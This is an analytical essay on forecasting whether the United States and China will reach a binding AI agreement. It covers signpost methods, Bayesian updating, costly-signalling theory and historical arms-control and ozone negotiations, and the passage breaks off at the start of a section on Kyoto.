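# Signposts for an International AI Agreement: Which Events Should Change the Forecast

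## How an event should change a forecast

A signpost is an observable event that a forecaster names in advance because its occurrence or absence would change the probability of a larger outcome. Analysts use signposts for outcomes that are too rare and too slow to judge directly, such as an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). No treaty yet binds both the United States and China to limits on the AI that their companies build, but most weeks bring news that seems relevant to whether one ever will. It is hard to decide how much a given piece of news should change the forecast.

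The outcome to forecast is a legally binding agreement among states, including both the United States and China, to limit or oversee advanced AI. A joint statement, a hotline or a regular dialogue between officials does not count, though any of these might be a signpost.

That definition covers a wide range of agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a demanding one, in which the United States and China would lead a group of states that would cap the size of AI training runs and restrict the more dangerous kinds of research until development can go on safely. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people.) A legal duty merely to let inspectors see large training runs would also count. In practice, the confusion is about the minimum that counts. Two governments can hold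 talks on reducing AI risks without negotiating any mutual commitment of the arms-control kind, a distinction central to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run them. The United States leads in both, but by much more in compute. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, expected 63% of AI computing performance to be located in the United States at the start of 2028, but they expected the American lead in capability to be only about two months at the start of 2027. The United States has used export controls, which forbid or license sales abroad, to slow China's access to advanced chips. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that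 fixes it permanently in second place. Campbell (2026), writing in September in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, reached a similar view that month, describing little trust and fierce competition but some signs that the two sides might talk.

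### Where the practice comes from

One version, called "indicators or signposts of change", comes from the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a short manual of March 2009 for analysts who judge foreign governments' intentions from incomplete and ambiguous information. The analyst first writes down the competing hypotheses and, for each one, lists the activities, statements and events she would expect if it were true. She then reviews the lists regularly and judges which hypothesis the pattern of changes best supports. The account of the method in *Indicators or Signposts of Change* recommends two lists for each hypothesis, one for signs that a development is approaching and one for signs that it is absent. Part of the method's appeal is that colleagues who disagree can argue over a shared list instead of over each other's judgement.

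A list of signposts does not show how much each entry should count, and one event may matter more than ten others. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles that Richards Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, offers a way to weigh them. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then works along each row to find the item's "diagnosticity", meaning how well it separates one hypothesis from another. In Heuer's medical example, a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness it is. Friendly words after a summit have the same weakness, since one would expect them whether or not a treaty was on the way.

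Military planners also use signposts. Dewar (1993), in *Assumption-based planning*, set out a method for the US Army at the research organisation RAND that starts from a plan rather than a forecast. In Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, the planner identifies the assumptions behind the plan and picks those that are both "load-bearing" (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable to some plausible event. Signposts are warnings that such an assumption is failing. The remaining steps are actions to keep the assumption true or prepare for its failure. Treaty forecasters can likewise ask which assumptions their forecast depends on. Someone who puts the chance of an agreement near zero may be assuming, for example, that neither government will ever accept foreign inspectors, and would then watch for any sign that either government might.

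*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes a project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that tied numerical crowd forecasts to scenarios for technology relations between the United States and China. Crowds do well on specific, near-term events but badly on the big questions that policymakers care about (Axios, *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, 2020). The researchers therefore broke each scenario into measures that anyone could look up, such as the volume of US–China trade, and had about a thousand people forecast those.

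The approach here most closely resembles the "conditional tree" in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers worked with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters from May 2022 to October 2023. They began with a question too distant to check, whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and looked for nearer-term questions whose answers would be most informative about it. They then put the best four to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where each forecaster gives the probability of the distant outcome twice, once assuming the nearer event happens and once assuming it doesn't. The gap between the two probabilities shows how much the nearer event matters.

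### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update, and it is easiest to use in odds. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Write *A* for "an agreement is coming by the deadline" and *E* for the event:

$$\text{new odds of } A = \text{prior odds of } A \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)}$$

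The prior odds are the odds of an agreement before the news. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event if an agreement is coming divided by its probability if none is coming.

Suppose the prior is 5%, and some event has a probability of 0.6 if an agreement is coming and 0.3 if not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so if the event happens, the odds go from 1:19 to 2:19 and the forecast rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. If the deadline for the event passes without it, that absence has a probability of 0.4 if an agreement is coming and 0.7 if not. The ratio is then about 0.57, and the forecast falls to 2.9%.

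Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible futures contain an agreement, and the event happens in 30 of those 50 and in 285 of the other 950. The event then happens in 315 futures, 30 of which (9.5%) lead to an agreement. It doesn't happen in the remaining 685, 20 of which (2.9%) lead to an agreement. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each case occurs, equals the original 5% forecast: 0.315 × 9.5% + 0.685 × 2.9% = 3% + 2% = 5%.

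A forecaster's current forecast should equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts she would hold if the event happened and if it didn't. If she thinks the event would raise her forecast but its absence would leave it unchanged, she has made a mistake, because she already expects her forecast to rise on average and should raise it now. People who follow a subject they care about often make this mistake by counting each encouraging event and forgetting the expected ones that never happened.

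How far the forecast moves in one case relative to the other depends on how common the event is. All three rows below start from a prior of 5%. The first is the example just given, and the other two use numbers chosen for contrast.

| Kind of event | Probability if an agreement is coming | Probability if none is coming | Likelihood ratio | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
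| Moderately telling | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Routine | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Rare and telling | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 51% | 4.1% |

A routine event, such as a meeting that both governments have already scheduled, should change a forecast very little if it happens but considerably if someone cancels it. A rare event should change the forecast more by happening than by not happening. Forecasters in a related study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, also treated the absence of an expected event as evidence. Those most worried about AI said they would become less worried if years of further progress passed without a particular set of dangerous capabilities appearing.

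Published forecasts seldom give both the direction and the size of an event's effect. On the page for Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, news stories carry tags reading "Increases Likelihood" or "Decreases Likelihood", but the tags don't show by how much. A paired Metaculus question about a US–China AI treaty is a better example, though only eleven people forecast on it. They gave the treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned the Chinese-owned app TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not, so a ban or sale would make the odds of a treaty about five times lower. The ban or sale has since happened without a treaty following, but this hardly tests the forecasters' ratio, since they thought a treaty improbable either way.

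The two probabilities come mostly from judgement, because there are no past AI treaties to count. The second is easier to estimate. There has been no agreement so far, so anyone can look up how often summits, statements or new export rules have occurred in years without one, although some of those years may turn out to have been the run-up to an agreement. For the first, the closest guide is the history of treaties on other technologies. The arithmetic is the same whether the event causes the agreement or only reveals that one is coming. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% of respondents thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent. On that view, an accident would be a cause, and the forecaster would still use the same fraction.

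Multiplying the ratios of several events is valid only if each event gives information that the others do not, and events in US–China relations often give overlapping information.

### Published starting probabilities

The 5% is a round number used to keep the arithmetic simple. For a real forecast, the most useful published starting point is on Metaculus. In June 2026, forecasters there (apparently 144 of them) gave 9% to the question "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" As the question is worded, a non-binding agreement would count, so the chance of a legally binding one by that date should be somewhat lower.

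An older question that comes closer on the legal side is whether both countries will be party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In August 2025, the 22 forecasters on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave this a 16% chance by 2030 and 25% by 2035. A treaty that only monitored development would count, so the condition is easier to meet than one that requires limits.

Small differences in a question's wording can change the forecast a great deal. In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 20% chance for 2030. Three months later, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be...*, which asks whether the two countries will sign such a treaty, gave a 35% chance for 2030. Signing is easier than becoming a party, which also requires ratification, the domestic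 step that makes a signed treaty binding. This explains some of the gap, but only 19 people had answered the second question, so its forecast could be wrong by a lot.

Experts seem no more hopeful. CFR surveyed 350 foreign policy specialists about the world of 2035, and more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented. The respondents saw a bilateral deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement, which is a good reason to watch those two countries first, but CFR called the prospect dim.

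The starting forecast affects the result more than most single events do. An event with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a forecast from 5% to 9.5%, from 9% to 16.5%, or from 16% to nearly 28%, so two people who agree on how strong the evidence is can still end up with very different forecasts.

### Why a deadline matters

A forecast with a fixed end date should fall as time passes without an agreement. Suppose the 5% is the chance of an agreement within three years, spread evenly over the months. After one year without an agreement the forecast should be 3.4%, and after two years 1.7%, even if there has been no bad news. This is still Bayes' rule, with a year without an agreement as the event. The first year has about a two-thirds chance of passing without an agreement if one is coming within the three years, and is certain to do so if none is coming. Each uneventful year (or month) therefore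 has a ratio below 1.

The even spread probably leaves the forecast too high as the deadline approaches. Governments need time to negotiate and draft an agreement, and more time to ratify it. If that takes at least a year from the opening of talks, and no talks have opened one year before the deadline, the forecast should already be close to zero, not 1.7%.

The same calculation applies to the published forecasts. In June 2026, the forecast for an agreement before 2029 was 9%. The passage of time alone would have lowered it to roughly 7.5% by early December, so a drop of that size needs no event to explain it, and a forecast that stays at 9% over those six months has in effect gone up. Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty* (2024) shows roughly this drift. Its 2030 figure was 20% in October 2024. Time alone would have lowered it to about 17% by August 2025, and the actual figure was 16%. The match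 is partly luck, because the figure was still 19% in July 2025, and the passage of time cannot explain a three-point fall in one month.

None of this applies to a forecast with a moving horizon, such as "within the next five years", which can stay the same indefinitely. It helps to check which kind of horizon two published probabilities use before comparing them.

### What makes a signpost good

A forecaster should name the signpost before the event. Afterwards, she can fit almost any event into a story of progress or collapse, and she will feel that she expected it. Writing down both probabilities beforehand prevents most of this.

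It also needs a threshold clear enough that two people who disagree about the forecast would agree on whether the event took place. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. A newspaper reader might well have thought this was the event in the forecast. The institute did not count it, because the question was about initial release and Anthropic had already released the models. If the question had been looser, the forecasters would have argued over whether the event had happened instead of discussing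 what it meant.

The strongest evidence often comes too late to be useful. A US Senate vote to approve an AI treaty with China would have a very large likelihood ratio, but it would be almost useless as a signpost because everybody would already know by then. Events that come early enough to help a planner, such as the first technical talks or a budget line for inspection equipment, are weaker evidence because governments start many things they do not finish. A working list still needs some of these early signs, even though each justifies only a small update.

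The last requirement, from Heuer, is that the event must be more likely in one future than in the other. Many dramatic events fail this test, most commonly statements by leaders, because a government can make them just as easily whether or not it intends to sign. A costly signal, meaning an act that a government would be unwilling to take unless it intended to sign, distinguishes the two futures far better.

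## Costly signals and cheap talk

Leaders' statements are weak evidence because a government that does not intend to sign can make them just as easily. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is sincere.

Acts can be better evidence than speeches, but a costly act that sincere and insincere governments would both willingly perform gives a forecaster no more evidence than a speech.

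### When free words carry information

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 when cheap talk can be informative, using a model in which a sender knows something and a receiver must act on it. In an AI version, government A has tested a new AI model and knows how dangerous it is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Government B hears A's report and chooses how strictly to limit its own laboratories, also from 0 to 1. B wants the strictness to match the danger, while A wants it to be 0.1 higher because slowing foreign laboratories also helps A commercially.

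B can't trust an exact figure, since A would always add a little, but it can trust some vaguer messages. Suppose A says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. B answers with the midpoint of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, A would like B to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both answers. Below 0.3, A prefers B's answer to "low", and above 0.3 it prefers the answer to "high", so A has no reason to lie. The larger A's bias, the cruder the messages have to be, and once the bias reaches 0.25, B can learn nothing from what A says.

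A forecaster should give more weight to talk about a danger that both governments fear, such as terrorists stealing a powerful model, than to talk about which country should lead. She also shouldn't treat vagueness as proof of bad faith.

Reputation can make cheap talk informative too. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, describes Anne Sartori's argument that states avoid bluffing because they will need others to believe them later. He also cites Shuhei Kurizaki's finding that states sometimes make threats privately to avoid stirring up the other side's public, so a private threat isn't necessarily insincere.

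### Four ways to pay

In 1970 Robert Jervis divided the evidence that states give about themselves into signals and indices. A signal gets its meaning from convention, and a dishonest state can send one as easily as an honest one. An index is evidence that observers believe is hard to fake because it is tied to what the state can do or wants to do. A speech on AI safety is a signal. The electricity that a data centre draws is closer to an index of the computing inside, though its owners may manipulate it once they know that someone is measuring it.

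James Fearon (1997) described two ways a state can make a signal believable by attaching a cost to it. It can sink costs, by giving up something it can't recover, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ both in when the state incurs the cost (now or later) and in whether the cost depends on what the state does afterward. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms.

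| Mechanism | When the government pays | Invented AI example | Average credibility at a cost of 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | It builds a $2 billion training centre for AI inspectors before talks begin | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | Its president promises voters to halt training runs above a fixed size if the other side does | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
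| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | It signs a ten-year contract, with no exit clause, to fund a joint monitoring office | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them by keeping its word | It deposits $10 billion with a neutral bank, which returns the money after five years of compliance | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

The last column comes from Quek's experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. A small cost made the threat more believable than no cost only when the cost was reducible. The results for the other three mechanisms fit Fearon's guess that a half-hearted signal mostly shows that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a full one.

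The rows are hard to compare. Scores for a threat that costs nothing ran from 3.11 to 4.45, though such a threat ought to be equally credible in all four experiments. The wording seems to have changed the scores by more than the highest cost did in three of the four. Politicians do appear to respond to such costs. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament and found that both of Fearon's mechanisms affected their judgements of resolve.

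### A reassurance game

Those experiments were about signals of resolve, which senders use to look tough. Before an arms agreement, a government has to show that it won't exploit the other side's restraint. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that a government can do this when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

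This example uses the payoffs in Yoder and Haynes (2020), *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two states are considering a full AI agreement. If both comply, a trustworthy state gets 2 and an untrustworthy one gets 1. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 1 if it is trustworthy and 2 if it is untrustworthy. Either type gets −1 if it complies while the other state cheats, and 0 if both cheat.

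Before the full agreement, each state chooses whether to take a first step, perhaps opening some data centres to the other side's inspectors. The payoffs from this step are those of the full agreement multiplied by α, the size of the step relative to the full agreement. Each state believes the other is trustworthy with probability *t*. If both take the first step, they go on to the full agreement. Otherwise trust collapses and both get 0 from then on.

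If *t* = 1/3 and α = 1, a trustworthy state that concedes expects (1/3 × 2) − (2/3 × 1) = 0 from the first step and 1/3 × 2 = 0.67 from the full agreement. It expects only 0.33 if it holds back, so it concedes. An untrustworthy state that concedes expects −0.33 from the first step and 0.67 from cheating on the full agreement, a total of 0.33. It expects 0.67 if it holds back and immediately exploits the other state's concession, so it does not concede.

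| Size of first step (α) | Trustworthy state: concede / hold back | Untrustworthy state: concede / hold back | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.20 | Both |
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 | Only the trustworthy state |
| 3 | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.33 / 2.00 | Neither |

For any *t* below one half, only the trustworthy state concedes when

$$2t < \alpha < \frac{2t}{1-2t}$$

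With *t* = 1/3, the first step can be any size between 0.67 and 2. Kydd's hopeful conclusion is that a suitable size exists no matter how low trust is. But with *t* = 0.1 the range is only 0.20 to 0.25, and no government can measure the stakes of an AI concession that finely. When distrust is deep, most first steps will probably be either too small to prove anything or too risky to take.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play this game for money. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If about half the players were trustworthy, as the design implies, those figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.5 and between 5 and 6. The effect was in the direction the theory predicts, but smaller. When trust started at one third, pairs of trustworthy players still failed to reach full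 cooperation 60–80% of the time at medium stakes.

### Gorbachev's moratorium and his troop cuts

On 28 July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August. The halt would last until 1 January, or longer if the United States stopped too. He announced it the next day. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) explains why Washington dismissed the offer. The United States was modernising its arsenal, while the Soviet programme had slowed. Some American officials also believed that Moscow had rushed through an unusual number of tests just beforehand. A Soviet leader who only wanted to delay American weapons would have made the same offer. He could also have withdrawn it overnight, as Khrushchev had abandoned an earlier moratorium.

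Gorbachev kept to his test moratorium for about 19 months while the United States carried out more than 20 tests, so it became a greater sacrifice the longer it lasted. It never produced a joint halt, but Bidgood and Revill credit it with reviving discussion of test limits, which helped lead to a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two older testing treaties in 1990. A forecaster in 1985 would have been about right to raise the probability of an agreement slightly.

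At the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men. The cuts included 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The 500,000 total was a weaker signal than the cuts in those three countries. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Soviet army was short of recruits anyway, and the men might come from construction brigades.

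The tank cuts were better evidence. Gorbachev was disbanding six of the 14 tank divisions counted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, and withdrawing assault units equipped for river crossings. An army planning to invade Western Europe needs these forces far more than a purely defensive one, so an aggressor would lose more by giving them up. On the day of the speech, though, the cuts were still a promise. Another Los Angeles Times (1988) article raised the problem that the promise would affect Western defence budgets before the cuts took place. A careful forecaster would have changed the forecast a little after the speech and more as the tanks left.

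Kydd's study of American opinion fits this reading. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh 2007) reports Kydd's finding that the 1985 proposals hardly changed American beliefs about Soviet motives, but that costly acts did, including the conventional force cuts and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Walsh objects that a change in beliefs doesn't necessarily change policy. The United States responded warmly on political matters but offered little economic help, because President Bush blocked the more generous policy that Democrats in Congress wanted. A convincing Chinese concession on AI could likewise persuade the White House without producing a treaty that the Senate would approve.

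### Whether the public punishes broken promises

A leader's statement is most likely to become a costly signal by tying the leader's hands, which requires somebody to punish the leader for going back on it. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost.

In a survey experiment published in 2007, Michael Tomz tested whether leaders lose public support when they make empty threats. He asked more than a thousand American adults about an invented crisis in which one country invades another. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In the other, he threatens to send troops, the invasion continues, and he does nothing. The invader succeeds in both versions, but 49% of respondents disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with 33% for the president who made no threat.

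Historical cases give less support to the idea of audience costs. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011, based on crises since the Second World War, that leaders seldom make threats so clear that they can't back down, and that voters care more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and, as Quek quotes him, found "little evidence" that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

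Both findings can be right, because Tomz measured what happens after leaders make an unmistakable threat, and the historians found that leaders avoid making such threats. A pledge therefore constrains leaders only if it is specific enough for voters to recognise a breach, and most diplomatic language about AI is too vague for that.

Cheap talk can also create political problems its makers didn't plan for. Soviet leaders signed the non-binding human rights clauses of the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, and dissidents then formed groups to monitor whether their governments were keeping them. Officials and campaigners might similarly hold a government to a vague sentence on AI in a summit statement, but the evidence comes when they start doing so.

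### Applying the theory to AI

*Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the crowd forecasts described earlier, is the fullest early application of costly signalling to AI. It sorts AI policies into Quek's four mechanisms. For example, public commitments to test models tie hands, and tracking the chips in data centres brings instalment costs. The case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' decisions about releasing language models. Signals can also backfire, and American talk of democratic AI may alienate partners who don't share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy.

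The study has two weaknesses as a guide to forecasting. CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. This excludes sunk costs, which the sender bears either way. CSET also counts licensing rules as sunk costs, although a later government can repeal them. Two months after the study, CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) highlighted an article by Owen Daniels on President Biden's executive order on AI and the need for clear signals. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

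Later work has mostly made the problem look harder. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose models make intentions difficult to read because a state can cheaply turn a civilian model to military use. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. It finds sunk and instalment costs poorly suited to this, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it has the lead, and so would accept the same costs. Tied hands work only if the penalty for breaking the commitment exceeds the gains from dominance, and voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

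They see more promise in reducible costs such as money held in escrow, though governments have little experience of using them this way. Intentions can also change when new people take office. They consider an extreme case, and expect reassurance to be easier if rivals doubt that such dominance is possible. They count private assurances as cheap talk too, but value regular diplomacy because it lets governments negotiate costlier commitments.

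### A test for announcements

Four questions distinguish most announcements that should change a forecast from those that shouldn't. They apply equally to the leaders' statements of 2026 and to AI companies' calls for international limits.

A costly signal should burden someone with the power to object, such as a ministry, an army or a large company, and the burden should be heavier for a government that plans to cheat. If nobody on the announcing side complains, the burden is probably small.

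A signal should be judged partly by how easily the government can reverse it. A president can withdraw a statement in an afternoon, but rebuilding disbanded army divisions takes years, and other countries can watch it happen. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want others to reciprocate to choose steps that are costly and hard to undo.

After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout. If a commitment appears in only one readout, the other government may not have accepted it, or may not want its own public to hold it to the promise.

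An announcement is easier to check if it includes a date, a staff and a budget. "The two countries will discuss AI risks" has none of these, so nobody can ever show that it failed. If the two governments announce that twelve named officials will meet in Geneva by 1 March, and that they have already set aside money for a permanent office, a forecaster can check on 2 March whether the officials met.

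## What came before earlier treaties, and before failures

Most of the signs people now watch for in AI diplomacy also appeared in earlier negotiations over other technologies. Talks on nuclear tests and on chemicals that destroy ozone ended in treaties that worked. Talks on greenhouse gases produced a treaty the United States never joined, and talks on the raw material of nuclear weapons have produced no treaty.

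### The test ban

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and people around the world grew afraid of the radioactive fallout. The Soviet Union proposed a test ban in May 1955, but as part of a plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases, which the United States was bound to refuse. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) treats most offers from those years as propaganda.

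The first sign worth taking seriously came in the summer of 1958, when scientists met in Geneva for two months as the Conference of Experts. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. Talks opened on 31 October, and for nearly three years none of the three countries carried out a full-scale test. By the end of 1958 there was a favourable technical report, a pause in testing and a formal negotiation, but the test ban treaty was still more than four years away.

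*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces most of the delay in reaching the treaty to inspections. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, expected the inspectors to be spies, and later wrote that they would have found his country "in a relatively weak position". In January 1959 American officials announced new data suggesting that the Geneva experts had underestimated how hard it was to tell the two apart. The US Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

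By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests. They left the number of inspections for their leaders to settle at a Paris summit in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. The test moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. American generals had wanted to resume too, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, and that October the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war.

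In October 1962 the test ban treaty was only about nine months away, yet anyone counting signs would have been far gloomier then than in October 1958. The Cuban missile crisis had made both leaders keener on an agreement but hadn't settled the argument about inspections. In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, while the Americans asked for eight to ten and Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to accept five. Those talks failed in January.

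On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that senior envoys would go to Moscow, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiations began on 15 July and finished in ten days, and the three governments signed on 5 August.

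Leaving out underground tests removed the hardest part of verification. An explosion in the air, under water or in space gives off debris, sound or radiation that instruments can detect from far away. When the Soviets resumed testing in 1961, American acoustic sensors identified the first explosion almost at once. Neither side needed inspectors on the other's soil to check a ban on such tests, so it no longer mattered how many inspections Khrushchev would allow. The exemption also helped Kennedy at home. He won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, by promising them a large programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty 80–19. But the exemption also allowed three more decades of underground testing. Diplomats didn't complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the United States and China have signed it but not ratified it.

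The main change in 1963 was in Khrushchev's position. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, suspected that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling. Better technology doesn't explain the timing. The experts had said in 1958 that atmospheric tests were easy to detect, and Moscow had rejected Western proposals for a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. In 1962 an American research programme found that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than people had thought, which ought to have made a full ban easier. But the Soviets took this as proof that inspections were unnecessary, while the Americans kept asking for them.

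Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, told Kimball and Boese that when the Americans arrived in Moscow, they telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, and nobody answered. Geophysicists were the people who understood underground tests, so their apparent absence was a better sign than most of the speeches that the Soviets weren't planning to discuss a full test ban.

The hotline is harder to judge. The US–Soviet *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created it took effect the day it was signed, and Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step" that he hoped would lead to larger ones. A larger one followed in under seven weeks. But the two countries also upgraded the hotline in 1984, and their next nuclear arms treaty came more than three years later. Enemies who don't intend to agree on anything else still want to avoid an accidental war, so an emergency channel,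 including one for AI incidents, should change a forecast only slightly.

### Ozone

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Johnson Wax, a large American consumer goods company, announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned most aerosol uses. European governments mostly didn't follow. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban.

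The leading country had a domestic law nine years before the treaty, but for much of that time the law seemed unlikely to lead any further. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, CFC makers and users formed a lobby group to resist them. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss from well over 10% to between 2% and 4%. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, stopped paying for research into substitutes. In 1983, four years before the treaty, the science, the politics and the industry's position all made an agreement look unlikely.

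In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on protecting ozone but set no limits on CFCs. That spring British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica, much larger than anyone had predicted. Researchers argued over whether CFCs had caused it, but the word "hole" caught the public's attention in a way that a declining trend never had. In 1986 the new head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. That June two DuPont scientists modelled the effect of rising CFC production and found serious ozone loss in almost every scenario.

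In a letter of 26 September 1986, DuPont endorsed a protocol to the Vienna Convention that would limit CFC emissions worldwide. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol a year later, promising to halve production by the end of the century.

The company had commercial reasons for changing its mind. By then it earned little from CFCs. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were still available, and only governments could change that. DuPont was fairly open about this in its letter, which put substitutes about five years away if regulation or the market supplied the incentive. This self-interest arguably made the letter better evidence, since a company that expects to profit from a rule will probably keep supporting it.

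The sign was still ambiguous. As governments reached agreement in Montreal, a DuPont spokeswoman told reporters that treaty-imposed cutbacks were unnecessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. DuPont decided only later to stop making CFCs, a decision its division head defended in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (Glas). Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* gives more credit to substitutes than to diplomacy. Their effects are hard to separate, because DuPont had dropped its work on substitutes when the threat of regulation faded.

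### Kyoto

The climate negotiations of the 1990s started with more in their favour than the ozone talks. In April 1995 the parties to the UN climate convention agreed to negotiate new commitments for rich countries only, with a deadline of December 1997. A UN panel of scientists had assessed the evidence. In July 1996 an American under-secretary of state called for legally binding targets.

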